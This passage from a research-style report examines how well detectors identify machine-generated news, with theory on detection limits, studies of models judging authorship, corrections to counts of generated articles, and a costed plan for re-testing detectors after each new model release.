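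The argument assumes that the articles are independent. A second theorem in the paper covers related texts and requires more of them. If every pair of the nine counts had a correlation of 0.5, as might happen when one operator reuses a template, the average would classify only 91% of batches correctly. The theory also assumes that one author, human or machine, wrote the whole batch. If a model wrote three of the nine articles and people wrote six, the expected average is 2.67, and the batch will usually pass as human. Because the argument relies on averaging several articles, it doesn't help an editor who has only one submission from an unknown freelancer.

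Chakraborty and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from news articles and Wikipedia passages. Its AUROC was 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs of texts by the same author. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Something else probably contributed to the increase, perhaps the larger number of training examples that pairing creates.

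### Is the distance shrinking?

Neither paper's mathematics gives the value of TV for a real model. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced models come closer to human writing and offered two experiments in support. In the first, they trained small networks of increasing size on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and the larger networks came closer to the original distribution. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web pages it was trained on. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group and counted the resulting sequences. The estimated TV fell as the model grew, at every sequence length they tried.

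GPT-2 is a poor guide to current models because it was trained only to continue web pages. The models that people now use to write news have also been trained to follow instructions, which gives them a recognisable style. In the English test by Macko and colleagues, LLaMA and OPT-66B, which lacked that training, were harder to detect than GPT-4.

A detector's results also set a minimum for total variation distance (TV), since its detection rate minus its false-positive rate can never exceed TV. Ren and colleagues found human and generated text almost perfectly separable in their experiments, even one sentence at a time, as long as the detector had trained on text like that in the test. Pangram's 34% detection rate on GPT-5.4's abstracts was thus a failure of that version of the detector. The rate recovered after Pangram updated the detector, which confirmed that the abstracts still differed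 from human ones.

### Fifteen models as generators and judges

In their cross-generation study, Yuan and colleagues separated progress in writing from progress in detection. They took 1,000 human texts from a public benchmark and had 15 general-purpose models write a counterpart to each, usually 150 to 300 words long. Each model then judged the human texts and all 15,000 generated ones, answering "human" or "machine" and giving a reason, which produced 233,428 usable verdicts.

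The researchers sorted the models into three generations: two from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024 and 2025, and eight from 2026. The table gives the mean F1 for each pairing of judges and generators, on test sets that were half human-written.

| Judges | Oldest generators | Middle generators | Newest generators | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 13.0% |
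| Middle | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 36.5% |
| Newest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 3.6% |

Averaged over all generators, F1 rose from 0.23 for the oldest judges to 0.93 for the newest. The two older groups did worse on average than a program that flagged every text, which would have scored 0.67. The oldest judges called most texts human, missing more than 80% of the generated ones. The middle group missed 40% to 48% of the generated texts and flagged more than a third of the human ones.

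The newest generators were harder to detect, but this effect was small compared with the judges' improvement. The newest judges missed 6% of the middle generation's texts and 13% of the newest generation's. When judges and generators came from the same generation, F1 still rose across the three generations, from 0.22 to 0.54 to 0.90.

The study ranks generators by mean F1 over all 15 judges, from Llama 3.3, the easiest to detect (0.74), to Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest (0.64). This ranking depends heavily on the older judges. Among the newest judges alone, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the hardest to detect, both with a mean F1 of 0.88, while Claude Opus 4.7, at 0.91, is the fifth hardest of the eight newest generators. The newest judges also differ widely in performance, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 0.99 as a judge and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 both averaging about 0.82.

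Four models recognised their own texts significantly better than texts by other models of the same generation, while three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised their own significantly worse. Zellers and colleagues had found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles, but only after they had trained it for the task.

A false-positive rate of 3.6% is too high to justify accusing anyone. The texts were also shorter than most news articles, which makes them harder to judge, and covered many subjects and formats besides news.

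### Frontier models against a commercial detector

Desai and colleagues found much lower error rates with newer judges and a more structured prompt. They tested 72 models from 13 laboratories, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on the same 860 documents. In a larger test of 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram 4.1.

More capable models were better detectors. Across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure, that score had a 0.94 correlation with accuracy at judging both who wrote the prose and who came up with the ideas. Recent models were not always good detectors, though. Nemotron 3.5, an open model from October 2026, averaged only 59% on prose in the larger test. Open models generally trailed closed ones, and the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83% on the smaller sample,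 compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Most of the remaining errors involved human texts that a model had rewritten or polished. Fable 5.2 recognised 96.5% of the fully generated documents in the sample but only 81% of the polished ones. In the most lightly polished version from one collection, the model had changed a median of only 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such a text counts as generated.

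Public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also collected 200 stories too recent to be in the training data of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, and had both models judge them. The two models' accuracy on prose was at most 1.6 points lower than on the fiction in the larger test. The researchers also replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, in case the models were treating old dates as a sign of human writing. The three leading models changed no more verdicts than when they judged the unaltered text a second time.

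The test closest to a newsroom's needs used 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of all the models tested. Nobody knew which were machine-generated, so the test compared each model's verdicts with Pangram 4.1's. Pangram labelled 188 articles as generated and 812 as human.

| Model | Share of Pangram's 188 that it flagged | Share of the other 812 that it flagged | Overall agreement |
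|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.2% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 78.2% | 0.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.1% | 3.4% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.0% | 20.6% | 78.6% |

The agreement figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that flagged nothing would have agreed with Pangram on 81% of the articles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with Pangram on less than 81%.

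Gemini 4 Carbon labeled as human-written 41 articles that Pangram flagged as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas measured Pangram's false-positive rate on news at 0.08%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one human-written article in a thousand, so a model probably wrote most of the 41. If so, Carbon was worse at detecting machine-written text in live news than on the benchmarks, where it caught 97%.

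The articles that Opus 5.5 flagged but Pangram passed are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 0.1% of documents known to be human-written, but it flagged 3.4% of the news articles that Pangram passed. Either Opus 5.5 mistakes some recent human-written news for generated text, or Pangram missed some generated articles. Desai and colleagues point out that models newer than their judges may have written some of these articles. A Pangram employee's involvement in the study matters most here, because treating Pangram's verdicts as correct makes any disagreement look like the other system's mistake.

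Price may decide the matter for some users. At standard rates, GPT-6.1 Sol costs about $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram 4.1 about $376.

### Naming the laboratory

If new models were losing their distinctive style, it should also be getting harder to tell which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues tested this on 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories. For the news articles, each model received the topic and length of an article published in October 2026 and wrote its own. Five models then guessed which model wrote each text, without a list of candidates.

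| Judge | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts traced to the right laboratory | Texts from the other eight traced to the right laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 95% of the texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and 99% of those by Gemini 4 Argon, although both models came out after it. Its training data could not have included their writing, so they must have kept enough of their predecessors' style to be recognisable. In news, for example, the judges associated Gemini with invented sources and quotations, and GPT models with hedged claims and frequent mentions of gaps in the evidence.

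The judges could rarely name the exact model. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and the leading judges usually named an older model from the same company.

A verdict of "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" is also weaker evidence than the table suggests. Fable 5.2 attributed many texts from other laboratories to these two companies, so it was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI. These percentages depend on the mix of generators in the test, and only 8 of the 34 came from the two companies.

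Fable 5.2 traced 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts to its developer, Moonshot, but none of those by its successor, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 and two other judges attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output, much as LMSYS trained Vicuna on ChatGPT conversations. Another possible explanation is that the judges name a famous laboratory whenever they do not recognise a style. That seems to be what happened for most open models, but the judges also noted Claude's particular traits, such as its dry wit, far more often in Kimi K3's texts than in those of earlier Kimi models.

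### What could reverse the trend

Distillation makes models resemble one another, which can help a detector because what it learns about one generator then carries over to others. Detection becomes harder only if machine writing moves closer to human writing. Desai and colleagues cite work that suggests it is moving away for now, as frontier models from different laboratories share a dense style that people find harder to read.

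Developers could make future models harder to detect. The bounds on detection apply to any two sources, including one person and a model adapted to imitate that person. Ren and colleagues cite a study of such imitations in which Pangram caught only 3% of the texts. But a low detection rate for one product does not show that the texts were indistinguishable from human ones. Ren and colleagues also adapted a detector to unlabelled samples, and it caught 93% of the abstracts rewritten to get past Pangram, most of which Pangram missed. As a group, the rewritten abstracts still differed from human prose.

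Human writing may also become more like machine writing. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that models wrote 31% of the good-quality web text from August 2026. They suggest that training on such a web makes new models better at recognising machine prose. People read the same web, and if they pick up its habits, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink because human writing has changed. Ren and colleagues leave open how well any detection method will work if human and machine writing converge while verified recent human text stays scarce.

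Any convergence between machine and human writing would probably show first in short items, where Pangram is already weak. A long article gives a detector many sentences to analyze, much as a batch gives it many articles, but a headline or two-line news alert may contain nothing that distinguishes it from human writing.

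## How far can counts of generated news be trusted?

Researchers estimate how much news is machine-generated by running a detector over a large collection of articles and counting the ones it flags. These counts are good evidence that generated news has become common and that small outlets publish more of it than large ones. The percentages are much less certain, and most are probably too low because detectors lag behind new generators.

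### Two counts of news

For *Machine-Made Media* (2023), Hanley and Durumeric collected 15.46 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and May 2023 on 3,074 news websites. Media-rating sites and earlier researchers had labelled 1,059 of these as unreliable and the other 2,015 as mainstream. Hanley and Durumeric trained their own detector on news written by 19 models, the newest of them a version of GPT-3.5. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of human articles from 2015, so they raised the threshold to 0.98, which cut that rate to 1%. The stricter threshold lowered the detection rate on articles that ChatGPT had rewritten from 82% to 64%.

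Over the 16 months, the average share of flagged articles rose by 57.3% on mainstream sites, from 0.88% to 1.39%, and by 474% on unreliable ones, from 0.39% to 2.22%. The share rose most on the least visited sites. Among mainstream sites, it rose by 2.13 percentage points in the lowest popularity band and by 0.36 points in the highest.

A cruder test by Hanley and Durumeric also showed an increase. They searched for stock phrases from ChatGPT's error messages, such as "as an AI language model", and the number of matching articles rose from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. However, Forbes, the Daily Mail and The Register were among the sites with the most matches, and some of their articles were probably reports about ChatGPT that quoted it.

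For their count of generated articles in American newspapers in the summer of 2025, Russell and colleagues started from 6,175 newspaper websites and kept the 1,528 with a working feed of new articles. About twice a week they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each. Pangram 2.0 labelled 5.2% of the articles as generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning it attributed some passages to a person and others to a model. The reported total of 9.1% therefore includes many articles that people partly wrote. The flagged share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones.

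To check for false positives, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022. It flagged five, or 0.1%. They also gave GPTZero 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as generated and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero flagged 392 of the first group and 10 of the second. If Pangram's false-positive rate was 0.1%, only about one in a hundred of its flags was a mistake, so most of the 108 articles in the first group that GPTZero didn't flag were probably generated. Two of the paper's eight authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote Pangram's technical report.

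### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The articles that a detector flags are a mixture of generated articles it caught and human articles it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen adjustment, after a 1978 paper. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used it in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* to estimate how many computer science preprints were generated. They ran a method based on word frequencies on papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody was generating papers, and it flagged 13.1% of review papers as generated. They used that figure as the false-positive rate for later review papers. They also treated misses as negligible, which is unsafe when the text may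 come from a new generator.

The formula cannot correct the levels that Hanley and Durumeric reported. Their detector's false-positive rate of 1% is higher than the share of articles it flagged on either group of sites in January 2022, so the formula gives a negative number of generated articles. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same formula for another purpose, sets such results to zero and warns that the formula assumes constant error rates across the whole collection. The negative result shows that the detector had a lower false-positive rate on these sites than on the test articles from 2015.

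The false-positive rate on these sites must lie between zero and the share of articles flagged in January 2022. The table shows the true share of generated articles in May 2023, calculated at both extremes using the 64% detection rate for ChatGPT's rewrites.

| | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, May 2023 | True share, May 2023, if no flag was a mistake | True share, May 2023, if every January 2022 flag was a mistake |
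|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream sites | 0.88% | 1.39% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Unreliable sites | 0.39% | 2.22% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

Unreliable sites had overtaken mainstream ones in either case, so that finding is fairly safe. The 474% relative increase is not reliable, because it is calculated by dividing by a starting share that might be close to zero. The true figure for mainstream sites probably lies between the extremes. Bloomberg and other news organisations were using automated writing software by 2019, so some of the early flags were correct.

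Misses are a much larger concern for the newspaper count than false positives, which hardly matter. If the detector flags 9% of articles, makes almost no false accusations and catches 97% of generated articles, the true share is 9 ÷ 0.97, or 9.3%. Pangram 4.1 reached that detection rate in the test by Desai and colleagues, but Russell and colleagues used a much earlier version and had no confirmed generated articles from these newspapers to measure its detection rate.

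### What a new generator does to the count

Now suppose that a third of the generated articles come from a new model that the detector catches only 34% of the time, as Pangram did at first with GPT-5.4's scientific abstracts. The average detection rate becomes

⅔ × 97% + ⅓ × 34% = 76%

and the true share is 9 ÷ 0.76, or 11.8%. Out of 10,000 articles, about 1,184 are generated and the detector misses 284 of them. The new model wrote 395 of the generated articles but only 134 of the 900 that the detector flagged. Anyone who studied the flagged articles would conclude that it wrote 15% of generated news, when it wrote a third.

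The error in these counts depends heavily on which models people use. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts published between 2009 and 2018, then ran 400 rewrites by each model through the detector Pangram 3.3.2. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model that Meta released about three months after that version of Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. With 9% of a collection flagged, the true share of generated texts would be 9.6% if GPT-5 had written them all and 44% if Muse-Glimmer had. Rewritten abstracts are probably harder to detect than whole news articles, so the range for news should be narrower.

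Across the 23 models, Pangram's miss rate had no significant relation to release date, so researchers can't correct a count just by assuming that the detector misses articles from the newest models and catches the rest. They would need to know which models wrote the articles, but some of the evidence for that is in the articles the detector missed. This problem is worst with private copies of open models, such as the one that CopyCop probably runs.

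Misses also varied by subject. Pangram classified 45% of the rewritten health science abstracts as human, compared with 27% of the social science ones. If its miss rate also varies by topic in news, comparisons between topics are unreliable too. Russell and colleagues found signs of AI in 11.7% of health coverage and 5.2% of crime coverage, and the real gap could be larger or smaller.

New models probably had little effect on the 2025 newspaper count as a whole. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, while Russell and colleagues were still collecting articles. Detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on OpenAI's earlier models caught just 27% of GPT-5's rewrites, but newspapers could have used GPT-5 for less than six weeks of the three-month collection.

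### When the detector changes

In the example above, the detector flags 9.0% of articles. Suppose its makers retrain it so that it also catches 97% of the new model's articles. The next month it flags 11.5%, an apparent increase of more than a quarter, although newspapers are publishing the same number of generated articles as before. Ren and colleagues saw such a jump on GPT-5.4's abstracts after Pangram's May 2026 update. When writers switch to a model that the detector doesn't yet recognise, the flagged share drops from 11.5% to 9.0%.

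Published figures for American newspapers are open to this problem. Pangram 2.0 flagged 9.1% of articles in the summer of 2025, and Pangram 4.1 flagged 18.8% of the 1,000 articles from November 2026 that Desai and colleagues collected. Generated news may well have doubled in that time, but the two studies sampled articles differently, and Pangram 4.1 was a much larger model trained on newer generators. Some of the increase could come from the detector, and nobody can say how much without running one version on both collections.

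Russell and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* by running the same detector, Pangram 2.0, on every year. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and a detector update cannot explain that rise. If anything, the measured rise is too small, since an older detector is more likely to miss text from the models of 2025 than from those of 2023.

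Running a detector's latest version on articles from every year doesn't fully solve the problem either. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors that were each trained on one of OpenAI's three latest models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. If a detector maker dropped old training data, its latest version would undercount generated articles from 2023 and exaggerate the growth since then.

Different methods can also give different estimates of growth on similar material. For computer science review papers, Elazar and Antoniak's corrected word-frequency method showed the generated share roughly doubling, from 12.9% in 2023 to 28.2% in 2025. Pangram's figures rose almost sixfold, from 7.4% to 43.3%.

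### A count with the errors built in

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has the most thorough correction for detector errors so far, but it covers the whole web and gives no separate figure for news. The researchers drew 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored the pages with two open detectors and used one statistical model to estimate both the share of generated pages and the detectors' error rates.

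They measured false positives on the 30 snapshots from before 2022. They had set each threshold to flag 1% of the human text in a test collection, but on these snapshots the main detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They measured detection rates on collections of text already known to be generated. Leaving out one collection that overlapped with the main detector's training data lowered the detector's estimated detection rate on fully generated English text from 90% to 73%. Keeping that collection would have made the final estimate about a fifth too low.

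The study estimates that 23.6% of pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. That narrow interval depends on the study's assumptions about how the detectors' error rates changed after 2021. The main analysis lets those rates shift once and then stay fixed. With no shift, the estimate is 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let the rates drift gradually, and the estimate for the latest pages fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the pilot data which version was right.

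A detector may flag more pages from after 2021 because more text is generated, or because human writing has changed and the detector mistakes more of it for generated text. Pages from before 2022 can't be used to tell which, and neither can the old opinion pieces that Russell and colleagues used as a check. Changes in human writing would raise the count, while unfamiliar generators lower it, so the two errors may partly cancel without anyone being able to measure either.

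Estimates of how much of the web is machine-generated also differ because they sample different pages. The study cites a Pew Research Center figure of 10% for English-language pages and another estimate of about 35% for English pages newly archived by mid-2025. Pew sampled pages of any age, including old human-written ones that lower its figure.

### What the counts leave out

None of these counts measures how much news is false. Hanley and Durumeric labelled whole websites, and point out that an unreliable site can publish accurate articles. On mainstream sites, the largest group of flagged articles was business news, including a Reuters report on the day's share prices.

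Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled as generated and 100 that it labelled as human, and found invented claims in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Because far fewer articles in the whole collection were labelled as generated, these rates imply that about 2% of all articles were labelled as generated and contained an invented claim, while about 4.5% were labelled as human and contained one. The second estimate rests on only five articles, some of which may have been generated ones that Pangram missed. Even so, a newsroom that fact-checked only flagged articles would probably miss many of the invented claims. Some of the articles counted may contain only one invented quotation, so these figures don't measure how many stories were wholly fabricated.

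The counts also show little about how people used the models. Of the articles that Pangram flagged in the newspaper study, 43% were mixed. Its label doesn't distinguish a reporter who had a model polish a few paragraphs from one who pasted in generated text for half the article. Some flagged passages may be quotations that a press office generated and the reporter copied in good faith.

The share of articles that are machine-generated doesn't measure how much machine-generated news people read. Russell and colleagues gave every article equal weight, but about 40% of those they could match to circulation figures came from papers that print between 1,000 and 7,000 copies a day.

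## What would continual re-evaluation of detectors require?

Correcting a count of generated news requires a current detection rate for each generator that newspapers use. Public tests of detectors rarely provide these rates, because some keep the same generators for years and others add new ones at most once a year. A test that kept pace with releases would be affordable, but finding human articles recent enough to test against is harder.

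### Tests with a fixed set of generators

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on more than six million texts by 11 models in eight kinds of writing, including news. Many detector makers were advertising an accuracy of 99% or more, but the detectors failed easily on text from unfamiliar generators and when the researchers changed the settings that control a model's word choice.

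All 11 models in RAID date from 2023 or earlier. In the May 2026 model card for Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues reported that the detector had classified 99.26% of 66,855 RAID texts correctly. They also warned against treating such scores as current, since anyone can train a detector on a public benchmark. RAID is still useful for checking that an updated detector can detect text from the models of 2023.

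M4 is a collection of similar age that covers more languages, although its news texts are not in English. The organisers of the 2024 edition of SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, built a detection task on it. For their 2026 study, Yuan and colleagues took 1,000 human texts from M4GT-Bench, an enlarged version of M4, and had 15 models write new counterparts. The human texts in a test collection evidently stay usable for longer than the machine-written ones.

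### Competitions that add new models

PAN, a workshop series on text forensics that began in 2007, has run a detection task called Voight-Kampff every year since 2024. Participants in a partner workshop, ELOQUENT, produce texts meant to get past the detectors. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, call this a builder–breaker arrangement. ELOQUENT scheduled its third workshop for September 2026.

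PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* describes the latest round, in which teams had to submit their software by 7 May 2026. The software judged essays, news and fiction one text at a time, without internet access, and the organisers warned that the hidden test set might contain texts by new models. The news in the training data came mostly from the previous year's set, with a few additions such as texts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

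The runner-up averaged 0.974 across PAN's five measures, on which 1 is perfect. The same team's two other detectors, trained on the same selection of texts, averaged 0.882 and 0.960. PAN's baseline, a simple word-frequency classifier, averaged 0.978 on the published validation texts, so the hidden test was probably harder than the validation set.

Hidden models seem to influence what teams build. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), an entrant's paper, reports that in the team's earlier attempt at a different PAN task, features tied to particular generators looked strong in training but were never triggered by texts from a new domain, while measures of vocabulary and compressibility still worked on every text. For the detection task, the team kept only 44 measures that apply to any genre and any generator.

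PAN's design still leaves gaps for a newsroom. PAN would not test detectors on a model released in June 2026 until the following year's round. None of its five measures is a detection rate at a strict false-positive rate. The published validation set has only about 1,250 human texts, and even a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of 0.24%.

PAN also dropped the mixed-authorship part of its task in 2026. In 2025, teams had to sort texts by how a person and a machine had shared the writing. *Overview of the 'Voight-Kampff' Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.65 for the best of the 21 entries, compared with 0.48 for the best baseline. Results that weak are a reason to keep testing detectors on mixed texts.

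The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a similar contest called GenAI. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results. Six teams built systems that summarised about 25 newswire articles on a topic in at most 250 words, and 11 teams built detectors. NIST added summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In the first round, the AUROC of the 50 detector entries ranged from about 0.4 to 1, and the entries did about equally well on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some generators produced text that most detectors missed, but a few detectors identified text from almost every generator.

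Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors improved over the three rounds, because a growing share of entries had an AUROC close to 1. Other changes could explain some of that increase. Only six of the 11 detector teams were still competing in the last round, and one of them made 92 of the round's 161 entries. That round also reused 270 generated summaries from the round before and had only 180 human summaries. NIST's leaderboard gave the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is too high to justify accusing anyone.

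The successor, planned for 2026, adds teams that write prompts for the generators and requires detectors to estimate how many readers would believe each text. NIST (2026) will run the detectors on its own servers against a test set that participants never see and that it may never publish. The February plan scheduled the scored phases between late July and the end of October. A later schedule on NIST's *GenAI* page moved the dry run to September and October and gave no dates for the scored phases.

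| Test | Latest round | News included? | How new generators enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 2024 | Yes | They don't |
| M4 and SemEval-2024 | 2024 | Not in English | They don't |
| PAN and ELOQUENT | 2026 | Yes | Organisers may hide some in the yearly test set |
| NIST pilot | 2024 | Summaries of newswire articles | Teams submit generating systems |
| NIST text challenge | Dry run, autumn 2026 | Not specified | Teams submit generating systems |

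### A test for every release

An editor needs to know, in the week a model comes out, whether a detector catches news written by that model. A protocol for this could reuse most parts of existing tests, but it would require a new test after every major release, whether the model is open or proprietary. Providers sometimes change models without renaming them, as OpenAI did about every three months with GPT-4o, according to Yu and colleagues. The evaluator should therefore also collect new articles from each proprietary model every quarter.

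The newest model should always be absent from the detector's training data. An evaluator can't make a company leave it out, but can test the detector within days of the model's release, before the company has had time to retrain. The evaluator can then repeat the test every week until the detection rate recovers, to measure the detection lag.

The evaluator should also run its own detector and never update it. If the commercial detector starts catching more of a model's articles but the frozen one does not, the vendor has probably improved its detector. If both start catching more, the model's provider has probably changed the model.

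Testers should send each generator several kinds of request, such as writing an article from a headline, writing one from a reporter's notes and rewriting an agency report. Pangram's detector caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's texts when the company chose the requests and 34% when Ren and colleagues chose them. A test with a single prompt could give a result at either end of that range.

Every detection rate should be reported at the same low false-positive rate. One human article in 1,000 is a practical limit, because 30,000 human articles would then give 30 false positives to set the threshold, compared with only three at a rate of one in 10,000. Evaluators should set the threshold on half of the human articles and measure the false-positive rate on the other half. They should also report results at the detector company's default threshold, which most customers use.

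Results need to be reported separately by generator, language, text length and degree of machine editing, because averages can hide large failures. Macko and colleagues found large differences between languages, and Jabarian and Imas found them between text lengths.

Editing matters at least as much. The benchmark OpAI-Bench takes nearly 4,000 human news articles through nine versions, with a model rewriting 15% of the sentences at the first step and all of them by the last. The authorship detector RADAR identified 99.9% of the untouched articles as human, but it flagged only 2% of the fully rewritten ones. Yu and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 0.99 for the same detector on news that GPT-4o wrote as a continuation of real articles.

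The evaluator has to decide which edited texts count as generated before scoring any detector. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found that many detectors do well under one definition and badly under others. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on human texts that a model had edited, because their test collections counted any machine editing and Pangram counts it only above a certain amount. Reporting results separately for each degree of editing lets readers apply their own definition.

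Each result needs to include the exact detector version and the test date. Pangram replaced version 3.3 twice within five days of releasing it. Masrour and colleagues describe the first replacement, 3.3.1, as a minor update that affects only documents of more than 450 words. The news articles that Jabarian and Imas tested averaged 460 words, so a change like that would affect a large share of ordinary news.

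Version 3.3 also rescaled the detector's score, so a threshold that an evaluator had set on version 3.2 would no longer mean the same thing. This is less of a problem for PAN, because teams submit their software as sealed, self-contained packages. If the organisers keep these packages, they can run an old detector on articles from a model newer than the detector.

The evaluator should keep every generated article with its prompt, date, model version and settings. Yuan and colleagues wanted to include more models from 2023 and early 2024, but could include only two because providers had withdrawn many of them. Stored articles let a later evaluator check whether an updated detector still detects a retired model's articles, provided the detector was not trained on them.

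### How many articles, and at what price

The number of generated articles depends on how precise the detection rate has to be:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the detection rate, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The required number of articles is largest when *p* is 50%. At that rate, a margin of five points requires 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0025, or 385 articles after rounding up. If the rate is near 97%, 385 articles give a margin of about two points.

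Desai and colleagues report that Pangram charges $0.05 per 100 words, or $376 per 1,000 documents at their average length of 751 words. At that price, 385 articles cost about $145. News articles of 460 words would cost about 40% less, so the estimates here are high.

Breaking the results down by type of article requires a larger sample. Three languages, three lengths and three degrees of editing make 27 combinations, and using 385 articles for each would cost about $3,900 per generator. Using 43 articles for each combination, or 1,161 in all, would cost about $440. Each language, length and degree of editing would then have 387 articles, enough for the five-point margin. A single combination, such as short, lightly edited Spanish articles, would have a margin of 15 points, so the test would reveal only a severe failure there.

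Confirming a low false-positive rate takes far more text. If a detector's true false-positive rate is *q*, the chance that it flags none of *n* human articles is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% at roughly *n* = 3 ÷ *q*, so an evaluator who sees no errors in that many articles can rule out a rate of *q* with 95% confidence. The table also lists the cost of using GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper general-purpose model that Desai and colleagues tested as a detector.

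| False-positive rate to rule out | Human articles needed, with no errors | Cost with Pangram 4.1 | Cost with GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $113 | $8 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $1,130 | $81 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $11,300 | $810 |

Desai and colleagues' result shows how demanding the last row is. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of their 9,687 trusted human documents, which rules out a false positive rate above about 0.03% but not one of 0.01%.

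Even a very good detector could fail a test that allows no errors. At the 0.0041% error rate that Pangram reports, version 4 of its detector would average 1.2 errors in 30,000 articles and have less than a 30% chance of making none. After one error, the evaluator would need about 47,400 articles in total to show a rate below 0.01%. Publishing the number of errors and the range of error rates consistent with it is better than declaring a pass or a fail.

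The human articles do not change when a new generator appears, so the evaluator has to rerun them only when the detector changes. Suppose there are 12 major model releases a year, and each gets the 1,161-article test in its first week and 385 fresh articles in each of the next nine weeks. That would cost about $1,740 per release, or $21,000 a year. Pangram released four numbered versions in the first seven months of 2026, or about seven a year. Running 30,000 human articles through seven versions would cost $79,000 a year.

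The total is about $100,000 a year for one detector, and nearly four fifths of that is for human-written articles. Running the full set once a year and 3,000 articles for the other versions would cost about $39,000. Generating the articles would add little, since Huang and colleagues paid about three cents per passage.

### Human news written after 2022

Those 30,000 human articles would have to predate ChatGPT for an evaluator to be confident that people wrote them. Even old text needs cleaning. Desai and colleagues excluded web snippets from before 2022 if someone had later added machine-written summaries to them, and they excluded all non-English documents because these might have been machine-translated.

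A detector with a low false-positive rate on older news articles may have a higher one on today's, because human writing changes. The only remedy Ren and colleagues know of is paying people to write under supervision.

Dycke and colleagues have shown what that involves. They collected more than 350 texts from 99 people who wrote in an editor that recorded every insertion, deletion and prompt. In sessions of about 90 minutes, each person wrote one text without help and then three with a language model, aiming for 350 to 450 words each. The recordings show which words came from the person and which from the model. The texts are mostly arguments, creative essays and explanations, and none is news.

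If each article takes a quarter of a session, or about 22 minutes, having people write 3,000 under supervision would take about 1,125 hours and cost $28,000 at $25 an hour. Writing 30,000 would cost about $280,000, roughly 25 times what Pangram would charge to judge them. These are minimum figures, because a reporter who has to make phone calls needs much longer for a story.

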